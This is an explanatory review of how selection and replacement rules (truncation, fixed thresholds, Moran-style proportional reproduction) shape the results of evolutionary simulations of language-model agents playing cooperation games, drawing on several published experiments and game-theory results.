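# Selection and replacement rules in evolutionary simulations of language-model agents

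## How a generational simulation of language-model agents works

In a generational simulation of language-model agents, a population of AI agents plays a game, some agents drop out, and new agents adopt strategies from those that did well. This cycle may repeat ten times or thousands of times. Each agent consists of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and a prompt, the text describing the agent's situation and how it should behave. Researchers use these simulations mainly to find out whether cooperation grows or collapses when many agents compete over a long time.

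Results so far conflict on whether cooperative or selfish agents take over. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) started populations with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. The cooperative agents took over more often than either of the other types in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that selfish agents came to dominate in all three games tested once agents played in groups of 64. The experiments differ in the game, the population size and how successful agents spread, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection mechanism or the scale explains the conflicting results.

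### The loop

Most of these experiments follow the same steps.

1. The experimenter creates a population of agents. Published populations range from 12 agents to 512.
2. The agents play a game with each other, usually for many rounds.
3. The program adds up what each agent earned. This score is the agent's fitness.
4. The program removes some of the agents.
5. New agents fill the gaps. They take over a label, a text or a piece of code from agents that survived or scored well, sometimes with changes. Any such change is a mutation.
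6. The new population starts to play.

One pass through these steps is a generation. The selection rule turns scores into chances of surviving or reproducing, and the replacement rule determines which agents are removed and when new ones replace them.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three agents, one aggressive, one cooperative and one neutral. After they play, the program copies the neutral agent and removes the aggressive one, so the next generation has two neutral agents and one cooperative agent. Without mutation, the aggressive type cannot return. The run ends when all the agents are of one type, which biologists call fixation.

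The rules for removing and replacing agents vary a good deal between simulations. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave each of 20 agents a starting balance of 1,000 currency units and removed an agent only when it went bankrupt, so in some rounds no agent left. In the 512-agent simulations of Willis and colleagues, no agent is actually removed. An agent looks at one randomly chosen peer and may switch to the peer's type, which changes the make-up of the population in the same way as removing that agent and copying the peer.

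The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text, stay the same across generations because the simulation does not train the model. Any evolution occurs in the labels, prompts and strategies used with it.

### Three games

The games are deliberately simple. Each is a social dilemma, in which an agent gains by withholding its contribution but the group gains if everybody contributes.

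In the donor game, the program pairs agents at random and makes one of them the donor.

Payoff: a donor that gives up x units loses x, and the recipient gains 2x.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a version in which every agent starts with 10 units and agents alternate between giving and receiving for 12 rounds. Everybody finishes with 10 units if nobody gives, but if every donor gives everything, average holdings rise to 15 in the first round and double in each of the next eleven, reaching 30,720. The donor gets nothing back from the recipient, because the same two agents never meet again. It can gain from giving only through reputation, a mechanism usually called indirect reciprocity. Each donor sees a short record of what its recipient gave earlier, and may give little to an agent that gave little.

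The second game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

Payoff: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two defectors each get less than two cooperators do. Suppose half of a large population cooperates and everyone plays one round with a random partner. Cooperators then average 1.5 and defectors 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the general result that in a large, well-mixed population, cooperators get less than the average at every mix of the two types, so their share keeps shrinking.

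Repetition changes this, because agents can now retaliate. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat agents earn 30 each, and two agents that always defect earn 10 each. When a constant defector meets a tit-for-tat agent, the defector earns 14 and its opponent earns 9. The defector wins that match but scores lower overall if more than one agent in 17 plays tit-for-tat, because those agents earn 30 from each other. Match length therefore matters a lot. Willis and colleagues used 1,000 rounds in 2025, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave each match a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. At 75 per cent, the game is close to a single round, and agents have little reason to cooperate.

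The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each agent has one unit, which it either contributes or keeps. The program doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all agents, including those that contributed nothing.

Payoff: 2 × (number of contributors) ÷ (group size), plus 1 for an agent that kept its unit.

In a group of four, each agent gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if no one does. If only one agent free-rides, it gets 2.5 and the three contributors get 1.5 each. An agent gets back only half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Free-riding is therefore more tempting in larger groups, even though everyone would still get 2 if all contributed.

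### What a new agent inherits

The simplest thing an agent can pass on is a label. In their 2025 experiment, Willis and colleagues gave each agent an attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and treated it as the agent's genome. A model had written 25 strategies for each attitude in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o had turned them into Python code. An agent drew one of the 25 at random before every match, so a copy inherited the attitude but no particular strategy. In the 2026 study by Willis and colleagues, the label specifies which company's model the agent uses and whether its instructions are Selfish or Collective. An agent that changes its label draws a new strategy from the 512 written for the new label.

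Inheritance is most exact when the inherited trait is code. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which LLM agents competed with ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, written as Python programs. A program that scored well was copied more often, and every copy was identical. For the LLM agents, the inherited trait was the model itself, so a successful Gemini agent led to more Gemini agents.

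Even when agents write code, a simulation may select among their instructions instead of their programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models wrote programs that could read the opponent's program before playing, but the types that grew or shrank in the evolutionary analysis were three standing instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deception, or deceive where that helps.

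Strategies written in words leave much more room for change. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor-game experiment, agents pass on a one-sentence strategy. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2023) used a short personality description as the gene, for example "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." They asked a model which move a person with that personality would make after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, and stored the answers as the agent's behaviour. Each new agent had a 5 per cent chance of receiving a version of the description that the model had rephrased to sound slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

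Pilgrim and colleagues went furthest by having offspring inherit the parent's whole system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each time.

When strategies are represented as labels, the population can only shift between types that the experimenter defined at the start. Free text can produce strategies that nobody planned, but a language model then does the copying and may introduce biases.

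### When a population evolves, and what else can change it

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from each other (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (transmission). Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and counted cultural inheritance as sufficient, so LLM populations can meet the conditions. In the donor-game experiment, variation comes from the randomness with which a model picks its words, selection from discarding low-scoring agents, and transmission from showing newcomers the survivors' strategies.

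Transmission is probably the condition that most needs checking. If a model rewrites a strategy so freely that the new agent no longer resembles its parent, high scores in one generation do little to improve the next, no matter how strictly the program removes low-scoring agents.

A population that meets all three conditions can evolve by selection, but that doesn't mean selection caused any particular change. If agents cooperate more in generation 10 than in generation 1, for example, the increase has at least four possible causes.

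One possible cause of a rise in cooperation across generations is selection. Cooperative agents earned more, so more of the next generation resembled them. This requires a game in which cooperators earn more than defectors, through reputation, retaliation or some similar mechanism. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners, selection favors defectors.

Biased rewriting can produce the same curve. If the model makes a strategy a little more generous every time it rewrites it, generosity will climb whatever the agents earned. For example, a lineage that starts by donating 40 per cent and gains two percentage points at each of the nine handovers between generation 1 and generation 10 will end at 58 per cent without any selection. There is good evidence that models shift texts in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed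 texts down chains of 50 rewritings, with no competition between texts. Toxic language fell quickly to almost nothing. Looser instructions shifted texts more, with "continue this text" having the largest effect, followed by "take inspiration from it" and then "rephrase it". The direction could also depend on the model, since some models made texts shorter over time and others made them longer.

Perez and colleagues did not measure generosity, so we can't infer from their chains whether a given model would make a donor-game strategy more or less generous. But newcomers in the donor-game experiment get a fairly loose instruction to modify the survivors' advice into their own strategy, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a bias toward generosity in this step might explain part of the rise they saw.

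A population can also change through chance alone, which is called drift. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one condition without any payoffs, in which the program removed two of the 20 agents at random every round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. After 25 rounds, only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained on average. If the surviving founders had happened to be generous, the population would have looked as if it had learned to cooperate. Similarly, when populations begin with four agents of each of three types, a third of the runs would end with only cooperators even if payoffs made no difference. Drift favours no direction, so it averages out over many runs, but one run or a handful can easily mislead.

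The last cause is adaptation during play. LLM agents can read the history of a match and respond to it, so their behaviour can change without any removal or copying. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had LLM agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, following the protocol of an earlier experiment with humans. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study, agents wrote a new program for each of ten rounds, and from the second round on they could first read their opponent's previous code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

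Adaptation of this kind carries over to later generations only if something preserves it, such as a memory that survivors keep. It can also magnify the other causes. An agent whose strategy is to match its partner's last donation will give more in a generous population than in a stingy one, even though its strategy hasn't changed. Pilgrim and colleagues prevented this kind of adaptation by giving their agents no memory and no feedback.

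All four causes can act at once, and they can work against each other, so a rising curve is not enough to distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a comparison, such as a neutral control run with the same turnover and rewriting, but in which removal and copying do not depend on payoffs.

### Why the rules come from evolutionary game theory

Biologists developed evolutionary game theory for cases where the success of a trait depends on what the rest of the population does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons why social scientists took it up. First, the "evolution" can be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time. Second, the theory's assumptions about rationality are often more suitable than those of traditional game theory. Third, it describes how a population moves from one state to the next, while traditional game theory mostly describes the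 states in which the population might settle. The second reason is useful for LLM experiments because researchers don't have to decide how rational a language model is, as long as strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

The rules also have to represent a process outside the simulation. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the boundary between generations could be the moment when users whose assistants are doing worse than others switch to new ones, or when providers change the prompts or underlying models of agents that underperform. Willis and colleagues use the first interpretation in their 2026 paper. Their 512 agents represent 512 users, who can tell each other which model they use, what general direction they gave it and roughly how satisfied they are. The users usually don't know the exact strategy their assistant follows, so only the label spreads. Pilgrim and colleagues are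 closer to the second interpretation, with operators who try different prompts, discontinue the poor ones and copy the good ones.

These readings are idealisations, as the papers acknowledge. Real users and companies do not all switch on the same day. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and preferences unrelated to payoff, and they present their results as indications of risk, not precise predictions. The two readings also call for different rules, because a user who hears about one friend's assistant has much less information than a provider that can rank all of its agents and retire the worst half.

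## Keeping the top scorers and replacing the rest

A provider that ranks all of its agents and retires the worst half is using truncation selection. After each generation, the program does the following with a population of N agents:

1. It sorts the agents by score.
2. It keeps the best k.
3. It removes the other N − k.
4. It creates N − k new agents from the strategies of the survivors.

Chance of surviving: 1 for an agent ranked k-th or higher, 0 for any other agent.

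Only an agent's rank determines whether it survives. Suppose the program keeps the top six of 12 agents, and the sixth has 101 units while the seventh has 100. The program removes the seventh agent, just as it would if that agent had 1 unit. An agent with 5,000 units is no safer than the one with 101. The experimenter could double every score, or replace it with its logarithm, and the same six agents would survive.

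The share removed is also fixed in advance. Six of the 12 agents are kept and six are replaced, whether all 12 triple their earnings from one generation to the next or all do terribly.

Because the size of a lead doesn't matter, a type with a tiny but reliable advantage spreads as fast as one with a huge advantage. When the program keeps half the agents and each survivor leaves one exact copy, such a type can double every generation. A single agent becomes two, then four, then eight, and by generation 5 all 12 agents are of its type. If the program kept only the top quarter, the type would take over by generation 3.

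Fastest possible growth per generation: N ÷ k.

The advantage has to be dependable, though, because luck that lifts an agent from seventh place to sixth counts as much as skill would. Drift can also be fast, because the program replaces half the population every generation even when all strategies are equally good.

### The donor-game experiment

Vallinder and Hughes used truncation selection in their donor-game experiment. Each run has 12 agents, all based on the same model. In the first generation, the model reads a description of the game, reasons step by step and writes a one-sentence strategy for each agent.

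The agents then play 12 rounds. Before donating, a donor sees its own holdings and those of its recipient, A. It also sees what share A gave in the previous round and to whom. If A gave to B, the donor sees what B gave in the round before that, and so on for at most three rounds back. In principle, this lets a donor distinguish a stingy agent from one that withheld a gift from a stingy partner.

After the game, the program keeps the six agents with the most resources. Six new agents adapt the survivors' strategies and also see the survivors' final scores. All 12 agents then play again. A run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs with each of three models.

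The cut treats the first and sixth agents alike, but giving newcomers the scores partly undoes this, because a model shown one strategy with 5,000 units and another with 400 may well rely more on the first. The experiment therefore selects once through a rule that the experimenters can state exactly, and again through whatever weight the model gives to high scores.

Cooperation rose across generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini 1.5 Flash it changed little overall, though it rose and then crashed in several runs, and with GPT-4o it declined in all five runs. In Vallinder and Hughes's charts of individual runs, the wealth axis ends at 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o; the maximum possible was 30,720. Newer models have superseded all three, so these 2024 results don't tell us how current models would behave.

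Even Claude failed to build up cooperation in two of its five runs. The first generation donated an average of 44 and 47 per cent in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population below some threshold of initial generosity is bound to end in mutual defection. The results fit that explanation, but the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten even if initial generosity made no difference.

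In each model's best run, the one with the highest resources at the end of generation 10, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. A Claude population that started at 50 per cent would reach 89 per cent after nine steps if they are percentage points, but 73 per cent if they are relative changes. Since these are the best runs, the typical change was probably less favourable to cooperation.

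If selection drove the rise, generous agents should have survived more often than stingy ones. They did so in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes take the Claude figure as a sign that the population's norms rewarded cooperators, although they call the effect quite weak. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38 per cent of the time, and two or fewer about 5 per cent. The counts are therefore better evidence that selection worked against generosity in the GPT-4o run than that it favoured generosity in the Claude run. Biased rewriting could instead explain the rise in the Claude run, since newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read.

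The strategies also grew more complicated. One Claude agent in generation 1 opened with a 40 per cent donation and then gave the average of the donations it could see, within limits. One in generation 10 opened with 62 per cent, used a weighted average with several adjustments, and added a bonus for the last 14 per cent of rounds. The bonus never took effect, because agents don't know how many rounds remain. Truncation keeps or discards a strategy whole, so a useless clause can survive if the rest of the strategy scores well.

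Vallinder and Hughes tested how much the results depended on two features of the game. Multiplying donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2 left the overall pattern unchanged. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, not the chain of earlier donations behind it, Claude's rise became smaller and Gemini's early gains disappeared. None of these tests varied the selection rule or the share of agents kept, so we can't tell how much the results depend on keeping the top half. Testing a different rule would have been cheap, since five Claude runs at $10.21 each would have cost about $51.

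### The last round and the announced rule

The schedule of this experiment can affect which agents are kept, a problem for anyone who wants to copy the design. Agents alternate between giving and receiving, so in round 12, the last round, six agents receive and the other six donate. If every agent followed the same strategy of always donating half of what it has, the six final recipients would end with 577 units each and the six final donors with 211. The program would then keep exactly the six final recipients, purely because of the schedule.

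Vallinder and Hughes corrected for this by having the agents play the game twice in every generation. They reset holdings and reputations between games, made each agent a recipient in the final round of exactly one game, and ranked agents by their average over both. In the example, every agent now averages 394 units, so only differences in strategy or luck in the pairings can separate them. Any experiment that alternates roles and selects agents by rank needs a similar correction.

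A smaller problem is that some pairs of agents must meet more than once. Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings to prevent this, which would rule out direct reciprocity, but each agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds. With strict alternation of roles, an agent can meet only the six agents in the opposite role. Donors see only the recipient's latest donation, which probably leaves little room for agents to repay each other directly.

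Vallinder and Hughes also told the agents about selection. They instructed each agent to end with as many units as possible, and added that "the best-performing half of agents will survive to the next generation". These goals can conflict, because an agent that wants to be in the top half has a reason to care what others hold, while one that only wants more units does not. A model that acts on the second statement could become less generous in generation 1, before the program has removed any agents.

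The announcement makes the results harder to interpret, because a change in behaviour may be a response to it and not an effect of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by never telling their agents how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt, and they list this as a difference from the donor-game study. To study both effects, an experimenter can vary them separately, by including or omitting the announcement and by removing agents either by score or at random.

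### Why ranking can reward harm

When survival depends on rank, an agent can improve its chances by earning more or by making others earn less. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) shows that in a finite population, agents with an evolutionarily stable strategy behave spitefully, acting to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any newcomer with a different strategy. The spiteful effect is stronger in smaller populations.

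An agent does not compete against itself. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) gives the comparison that determines whether a newcomer can spread.

Relative payoff: own payoff − average payoff of the other N − 1 agents.

In an infinite population, harming one rival has no effect on the average score. With 12 agents, an agent that reduces one rival's score by 11 units lowers the average of its 11 rivals by 1 unit, which helps it as much as earning 1 unit.

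In one version of the donor game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors punish a recipient by giving up x units to remove 2x from it. By Schaffer's measure, punishing in a group of 12 lowers the donor's relative payoff by about 0.82x, because the donor loses x while the average of the other 11 falls by only 2x/11. The donor would break even in a population of three and gain only in a population of two.

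Truncation, however, compares an agent with the rivals closest to the cutoff rather than with the average. For example, if four of the 12 agents are selected, the seventh-ranked agent might give up 5 units to punish the sixth.

| Rank before | Units before | Units after | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 120 | 120 | Yes |
| 6th | 103 | 93 | No |
| 7th | 100 | 95 | Yes |
| 8th | 90 | 90 | No |

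The punisher has fewer units than before, and the group has lost 15 units, but the punisher survives in its rival's place. This works whenever x is larger than the gap to the sixth agent (3 units here) and smaller than the lead over the eighth (10 units). Harming the leader would not help the punisher, because the leader would stay above the cut.

Ranking penalises gifts for the same reason. A donor that gives x loses x and raises a competitor's payoff by 2x, so its relative payoff falls by about 1.18x. If the seventh agent gave 5 units to the sixth, the gap between them would grow from 3 to 18. A reputation for generosity has to bring in enough to make up for this extra loss.

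In *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, Konrad and Morath (2011) describe two opposing effects of an agent's effort when two groups compete for a prize. The effort lowers the rival group's expected payoff, which improves the agent's relative standing. But it also helps teammates who didn't make that effort, which lowers the agent's standing relative to them. An experimenter who puts agents in teams but ranks them individually should expect both effects.

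Donors in the Vallinder and Hughes experiment could hardly have planned the manoeuvre in the table, because they don't choose their partners, see only two agents' holdings, and don't know where the cut will fall. But selection doesn't require a plan. If strategies that punish happened to get agents over the cut more often, newcomers would see more of those strategies.

The results give little sign that ranking encouraged spite. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in 0.06 per cent. Average resources fell substantially for Gemini, changed little for GPT-4o and rose for Claude. All three models faced the same selection rule, so the rule cannot explain why Gemini punished over 200 times as often as Claude. To show that ranking did encourage spite, researchers would need to find that punishment spread over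 the generations and check whether agents punished free-riders or just their close competitors.

Claude agents punished others in 0.06 per cent of encounters, or roughly four times in the about 7,200 encounters across five runs. So few punishments can hardly have made the populations richer directly. The instructions warned agents that others might punish them, and the threat may have been enough to encourage giving. The improvement may also be luck, since each condition had only five runs and the results differed greatly between runs.

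### What theory says about truncation

In some games, a type does best when it is rare. Suppose two agents earn 1 unit each if one is type A and the other type B, and nothing if their types match. The rarer type earns more, so one would expect the population to settle at half A and half B.

When the rarer of two agent types scores higher, truncation usually doesn't bring the population to a stable mix. Say four A agents and eight B agents all play each other, and the simulation keeps the top six and copies each once. The A agents all score higher, so four A and two B survive, and the next generation has eight A and four B. B is now rarer, so the reverse happens, and the population keeps swinging between four and eight A agents. In a very large population that starts with 40 per cent A, the share goes to 80, 60, 20 and back to 40 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the first two generations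 would see type A double and might conclude that it was winning.

Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005) studied this problem in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, using simple games with a stable mixture of types in which no agent would gain by switching. Selection in proportion to payoff leads populations to that mixture. Truncation, linear ranking and tournament selection, which all use only the order of the scores, never did. Under these three methods, populations settled at points with no justification in game theory, cycled or behaved chaotically. Boltzmann selection, in which the chance of reproducing rises exponentially with the score, reached the mixture only when selection was weak.

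These results matter for games in which cooperators and defectors can coexist, but not for the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. In games that allow coexistence, a cut by rank can make cooperation swing up and down or eliminate a type, even though the game's equilibrium is a stable mixture. Ficici and colleagues also warn that when such a simulation is used to model another system, its behaviour can depend heavily on details of selection that nobody thought critical.

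Truncation causes a different problem when payoffs vary more in some pairings of strategies than in others. In *Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation*, Bauch and Morsky (2016) compared truncation with the standard equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type grows when its average payoff exceeds the population's average. They distinguish independent truncation, where the survival threshold is a fixed payoff, from dependent truncation, where it depends on how the population does, as when the experimenter keeps the top half. With a fixed threshold, truncation gives the standard equation if payoffs vary equally in all pairings. If the variation is unequal, the experimenter's choice of threshold can make any state in which some type is missing, such as a population of pure defectors, stable or unstable.

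For example, suppose half of a large population are cooperators, whose scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and half are defectors, whose scores average 9 with a standard deviation of 4. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve.

- **Keep the top half.** The cut falls at 9.8, and 58 per cent of the survivors are cooperators.
- **Keep the top eighth.** The cut falls at about 12, and 91 per cent of the survivors are defectors.

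The share of agents kept can change which strategies survive, even when the game and the scores are the same. A strict cut favors strategies that occasionally score very high, even if they do worse on average. An experimenter who reports a rise or fall in cooperation should therefore check whether it holds under a different cut.

### Removing only the agents that fail

The alternative to ranking is a fixed threshold, where an agent survives if it scores above the threshold, however well the others do. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) analyzes this form of truncation, in which players whose average payoff falls below the threshold leave no offspring. The population may then keep all its types, lose some of them or die out completely.

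All three outcomes can occur in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3. A threshold of 1 removes nobody, so selection has no effect. A threshold of 2 removes all the cooperators, and the remaining defectors then score only 1 each, fall below the threshold and disappear too. Keeping the top half would also eliminate the cooperators in one generation, but it would then replace half of the defectors every generation after that, and the population could never die out.

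A fixed cutoff score also affects whether harming others helps a strategy spread. Ireland gives an example with four players in two separate pairs. One player tries a new strategy that leaves it with −1 and its opponent with −10, while the two players in the other pair get 2 each. The player's score is higher than the other three players' average of −2, so the new strategy can spread by Schaffer's test. A program that removed only the lowest-ranked player would keep the aggressor and discard its victim, while one that removed everyone below zero would discard both. Ireland uses the zero cutoff to define a stricter test, in which a harmful strategy can spread only if the agent using it does not score below zero.

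The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how the strength of selection can change when agents are removed for falling below a fixed line. Agents get 100 currency units for every arithmetic answer they submit. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500 units, so an agent breaks even at 80 per cent accuracy. By the last round, average accuracy was 94 per cent and agents were gaining about 70 units a round, so few were in danger. In the other version, agents pay 1 unit for every token (roughly a word fragment) they produce, so they break even at 100 tokens. They still used 160 on average in the last round, so a typical agent was losing 60 units a round and heading for bankruptcy. Over the whole experiment, the program removed an average of 0.74 of the 20 agents per round in the first market and 1.99 in the second, whereas truncation would have removed the same number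 in both.

Their design removed agents at a fixed threshold, bankruptcy, but chose parents by rank. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. An agent could therefore still benefit from harming its rivals, if it had a way to do so, because that might put it among the top five. Papers often describe only one of these rules prominently, so it helps to check both.

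*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use rank to decide which agents die or reproduce. Its agents are hunter-gatherers that gradually lose health points and regain them by collecting plants or hunting. An agent dies when its health reaches zero or when it reaches a maximum age. An agent that is old and healthy enough can reproduce, but doing so lowers its own health, and its offspring start out so weak that they usually need food from a parent. Deaths don't trigger births, so the population can grow, shrink or die out.

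Each run started with eight agents based on GPT-4.1-mini, two of each of four moral types:

- **Selfish agents** reproduce but don't look after their offspring.
- **Kin-focused agents** care for relatives.
- **Reciprocal agents** care for those who show similar concern for others.
- **Universal agents** care for everyone and reject violence.

When food was plentiful, cooperation was easy to arrange and agents could see each other's types, the kin-focused agents came to dominate. They avoided conflicts over sharing and had offspring early. When agents had to infer each other's types, kin-focused and universal agents both lasted to the end, but others often mistook reciprocal agents for selfish ones because reciprocal agents punished defectors. When social interaction took a lot of effort, selfish agents took over because the more moral agents spent too much of their time negotiating instead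 of finding food.

These are single illustrative runs. The last result is particularly uncertain because it comes from the first version of the study, and the version published at the ACL conference in 2026 reports a different outcome. The simulation also differs from the donor game in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the removal rule.

The rules for violence show what changes when rank no longer matters. An agent that fights loses 1 health point to injure another and gains no health from it. Under truncation, that small loss could be worth taking to get above the cut, but here it only brings the attacker closer to death. A successful robber, however, takes the victim's health points. Fighting can also help the attacker indirectly when food is scarce, since a dead rival leaves more plants for the survivors. Agents that draw on the same limited supply are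 still competing with each other, so an experimenter who wants survival to depend on an agent's own performance must look at the resources as well as the removal rule.

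## Reproducing in proportion to payoff

Truncation ignores the size of a lead. Under proportional selection, an agent that earns twice as much is twice as likely to leave a copy. The best-known rule of this kind is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran published in 1958 as a model in genetics. Each generation has four steps:

1. All N agents play, and the program adds up what each one earned.
2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness.
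3. It picks one agent to remove, and every agent is equally likely to go.
4. The copy takes the removed agent's place.

Chance of leaving a copy: own fitness ÷ total fitness of the population.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) compares the second step to a roulette wheel on which fitter agents have wider sections. Suppose 11 agents earn 10 units each and the twelfth earns 20. The top agent has a 15 per cent chance of being copied, and each of the others has about 8 per cent. All 12 have the same 8 per cent chance of being removed, so the best agent can disappear while a poor one multiplies.

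Change is also slow, because at most one agent in 12 is new each generation, compared with six under Vallinder and Hughes's rule. The related Wright–Fisher process is faster because it draws the entire next generation from the parents' offspring at once. Suzuki and Arita's personality model also uses roulette-wheel selection to choose parents.

### The chance of taking over

Without mutation, a lost type never returns, so every Moran run eventually ends in fixation, whatever the payoffs. A run that ends with 12 cooperators is therefore not evidence by itself that selection favoured cooperation. To test that, the experimenter has to repeat the run many times and count how often each type takes over.

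The baseline for the count is the result expected when payoffs make no difference. In that case, each original agent is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole final population, so a type's chance of taking over equals its starting share.

Neutral baseline: number of agents of that type at the start ÷ N.

In a population of 12, the baseline chance of taking over is 33 per cent for a type that starts with four agents, 67 per cent for one that starts with eight and 8.3 per cent for one that starts with a single agent. Selection has helped a type only if it takes over more often than its baseline.

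When payoffs do matter and there are two types, A and B, the number of A agents changes like the chips of a gambler who bets one at a time until he has all the chips or none. It changes only when the program copies an agent of one type and removes an agent of the other. With i agents of type A in a population of N, the chance of gaining one is proportional to i × (fitness of A) × (N − i), and the chance of losing one to (N − i) × (fitness of B) × i. The group sizes cancel, so the odds of a gain against a loss equal the ratio of A's fitness to B's.

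In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues use these odds to calculate the chance that a single A agent takes over a population of B agents.

If a population of N agents has one agent of type A and the rest are type B, the probability that A reaches fixation is 1 ÷ (1 + q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂…q₍N−1₎), where qᵢ is B's fitness divided by A's when there are i agents of type A.

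If every q is 1, the denominator is N and the chance is 1/N, the neutral baseline. If the population starts with m agents of type A, the numerator is the sum of the first m terms of the denominator instead of 1. The formula is simpler when A's fitness is always r times B's.

Chance of fixation from m agents, constant advantage r: (1 − r⁻ᵐ) ÷ (1 − r⁻ᴺ).

If four of 12 agents consistently earn 10 per cent more than the rest, their type takes over in 47 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent if they had no advantage. They still lose more often than they win, and an experimenter with only five runs would be very unlikely to detect the advantage.

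In games where each type does best when it is rare, one type still eventually takes over the whole population, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size. A large simulation of such a game may end long before then, so a mixed population at the end does not mean that a takeover was nearly complete.

### Adding the same amount to every payoff

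Suppose four of 12 agents are type A and earn 2 units each, while the other eight are type B and earn 1. An A agent is then twice as likely as a B agent to leave a copy, and type A takes over in 94 per cent of runs. If every agent earns 10 extra units, the gap is still 1 unit, but the payoffs are 12 and 11, so an A agent is only 9 per cent more likely to leave a copy. Type A then takes over in 45 per cent of runs, not far above the 33 per cent expected if both types earned the same.

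Truncation would give the same result with or without the bonus, because the order of the scores doesn't change. Doubling every payoff has no effect under either rule.

An experimenter can add such a constant without noticing. In the market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, agents start with 1,000 units. If a Moran process used their final balances as fitness, a round's profit of 100 units would barely affect who reproduced. Using only the profit would make selection much stronger, but it would fail whenever an agent made a loss, because the probability of reproducing can't be negative.

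Theorists often add a constant on purpose, to control the strength of selection.

Fitness: 1 − β + β × payoff.

At β = 0 all agents have a fitness of 1 and only drift remains. At β = 1 fitness equals payoff. Traulsen and Hauert also describe an exponential version, in which fitness is e raised to the power β × payoff. This version allows negative payoffs, and adding the same bonus to every agent's payoff has no effect because it multiplies every agent's fitness by the same factor. Unlike when fitness equals payoff, however, doubling the payoffs makes selection stronger. A paper that says only that agents reproduced "in proportion to fitness" therefore omits how payoff was converted to fitness, which readers need to know.

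### The one-third rule

In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat outscores constant defection only if more than one agent in 17 uses it. Below that share, tit-for-tat always dies out in an infinite population, but in a finite one it can spread from a single agent past the threshold by luck, and selection then favours it. Nowak and colleagues worked out when this gives the single agent's strategy a greater than 1/N chance of taking over, where N is the population size.

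For large populations the answer is the one-third rule. A single A agent has a better chance than a neutral one if A already outearns B when A makes up a third of the population. The rule assumes that:

- each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that both an all-A and an all-B population resist small invasions;
- there is no mutation;
- selection is weak, so payoffs contribute little to fitness;
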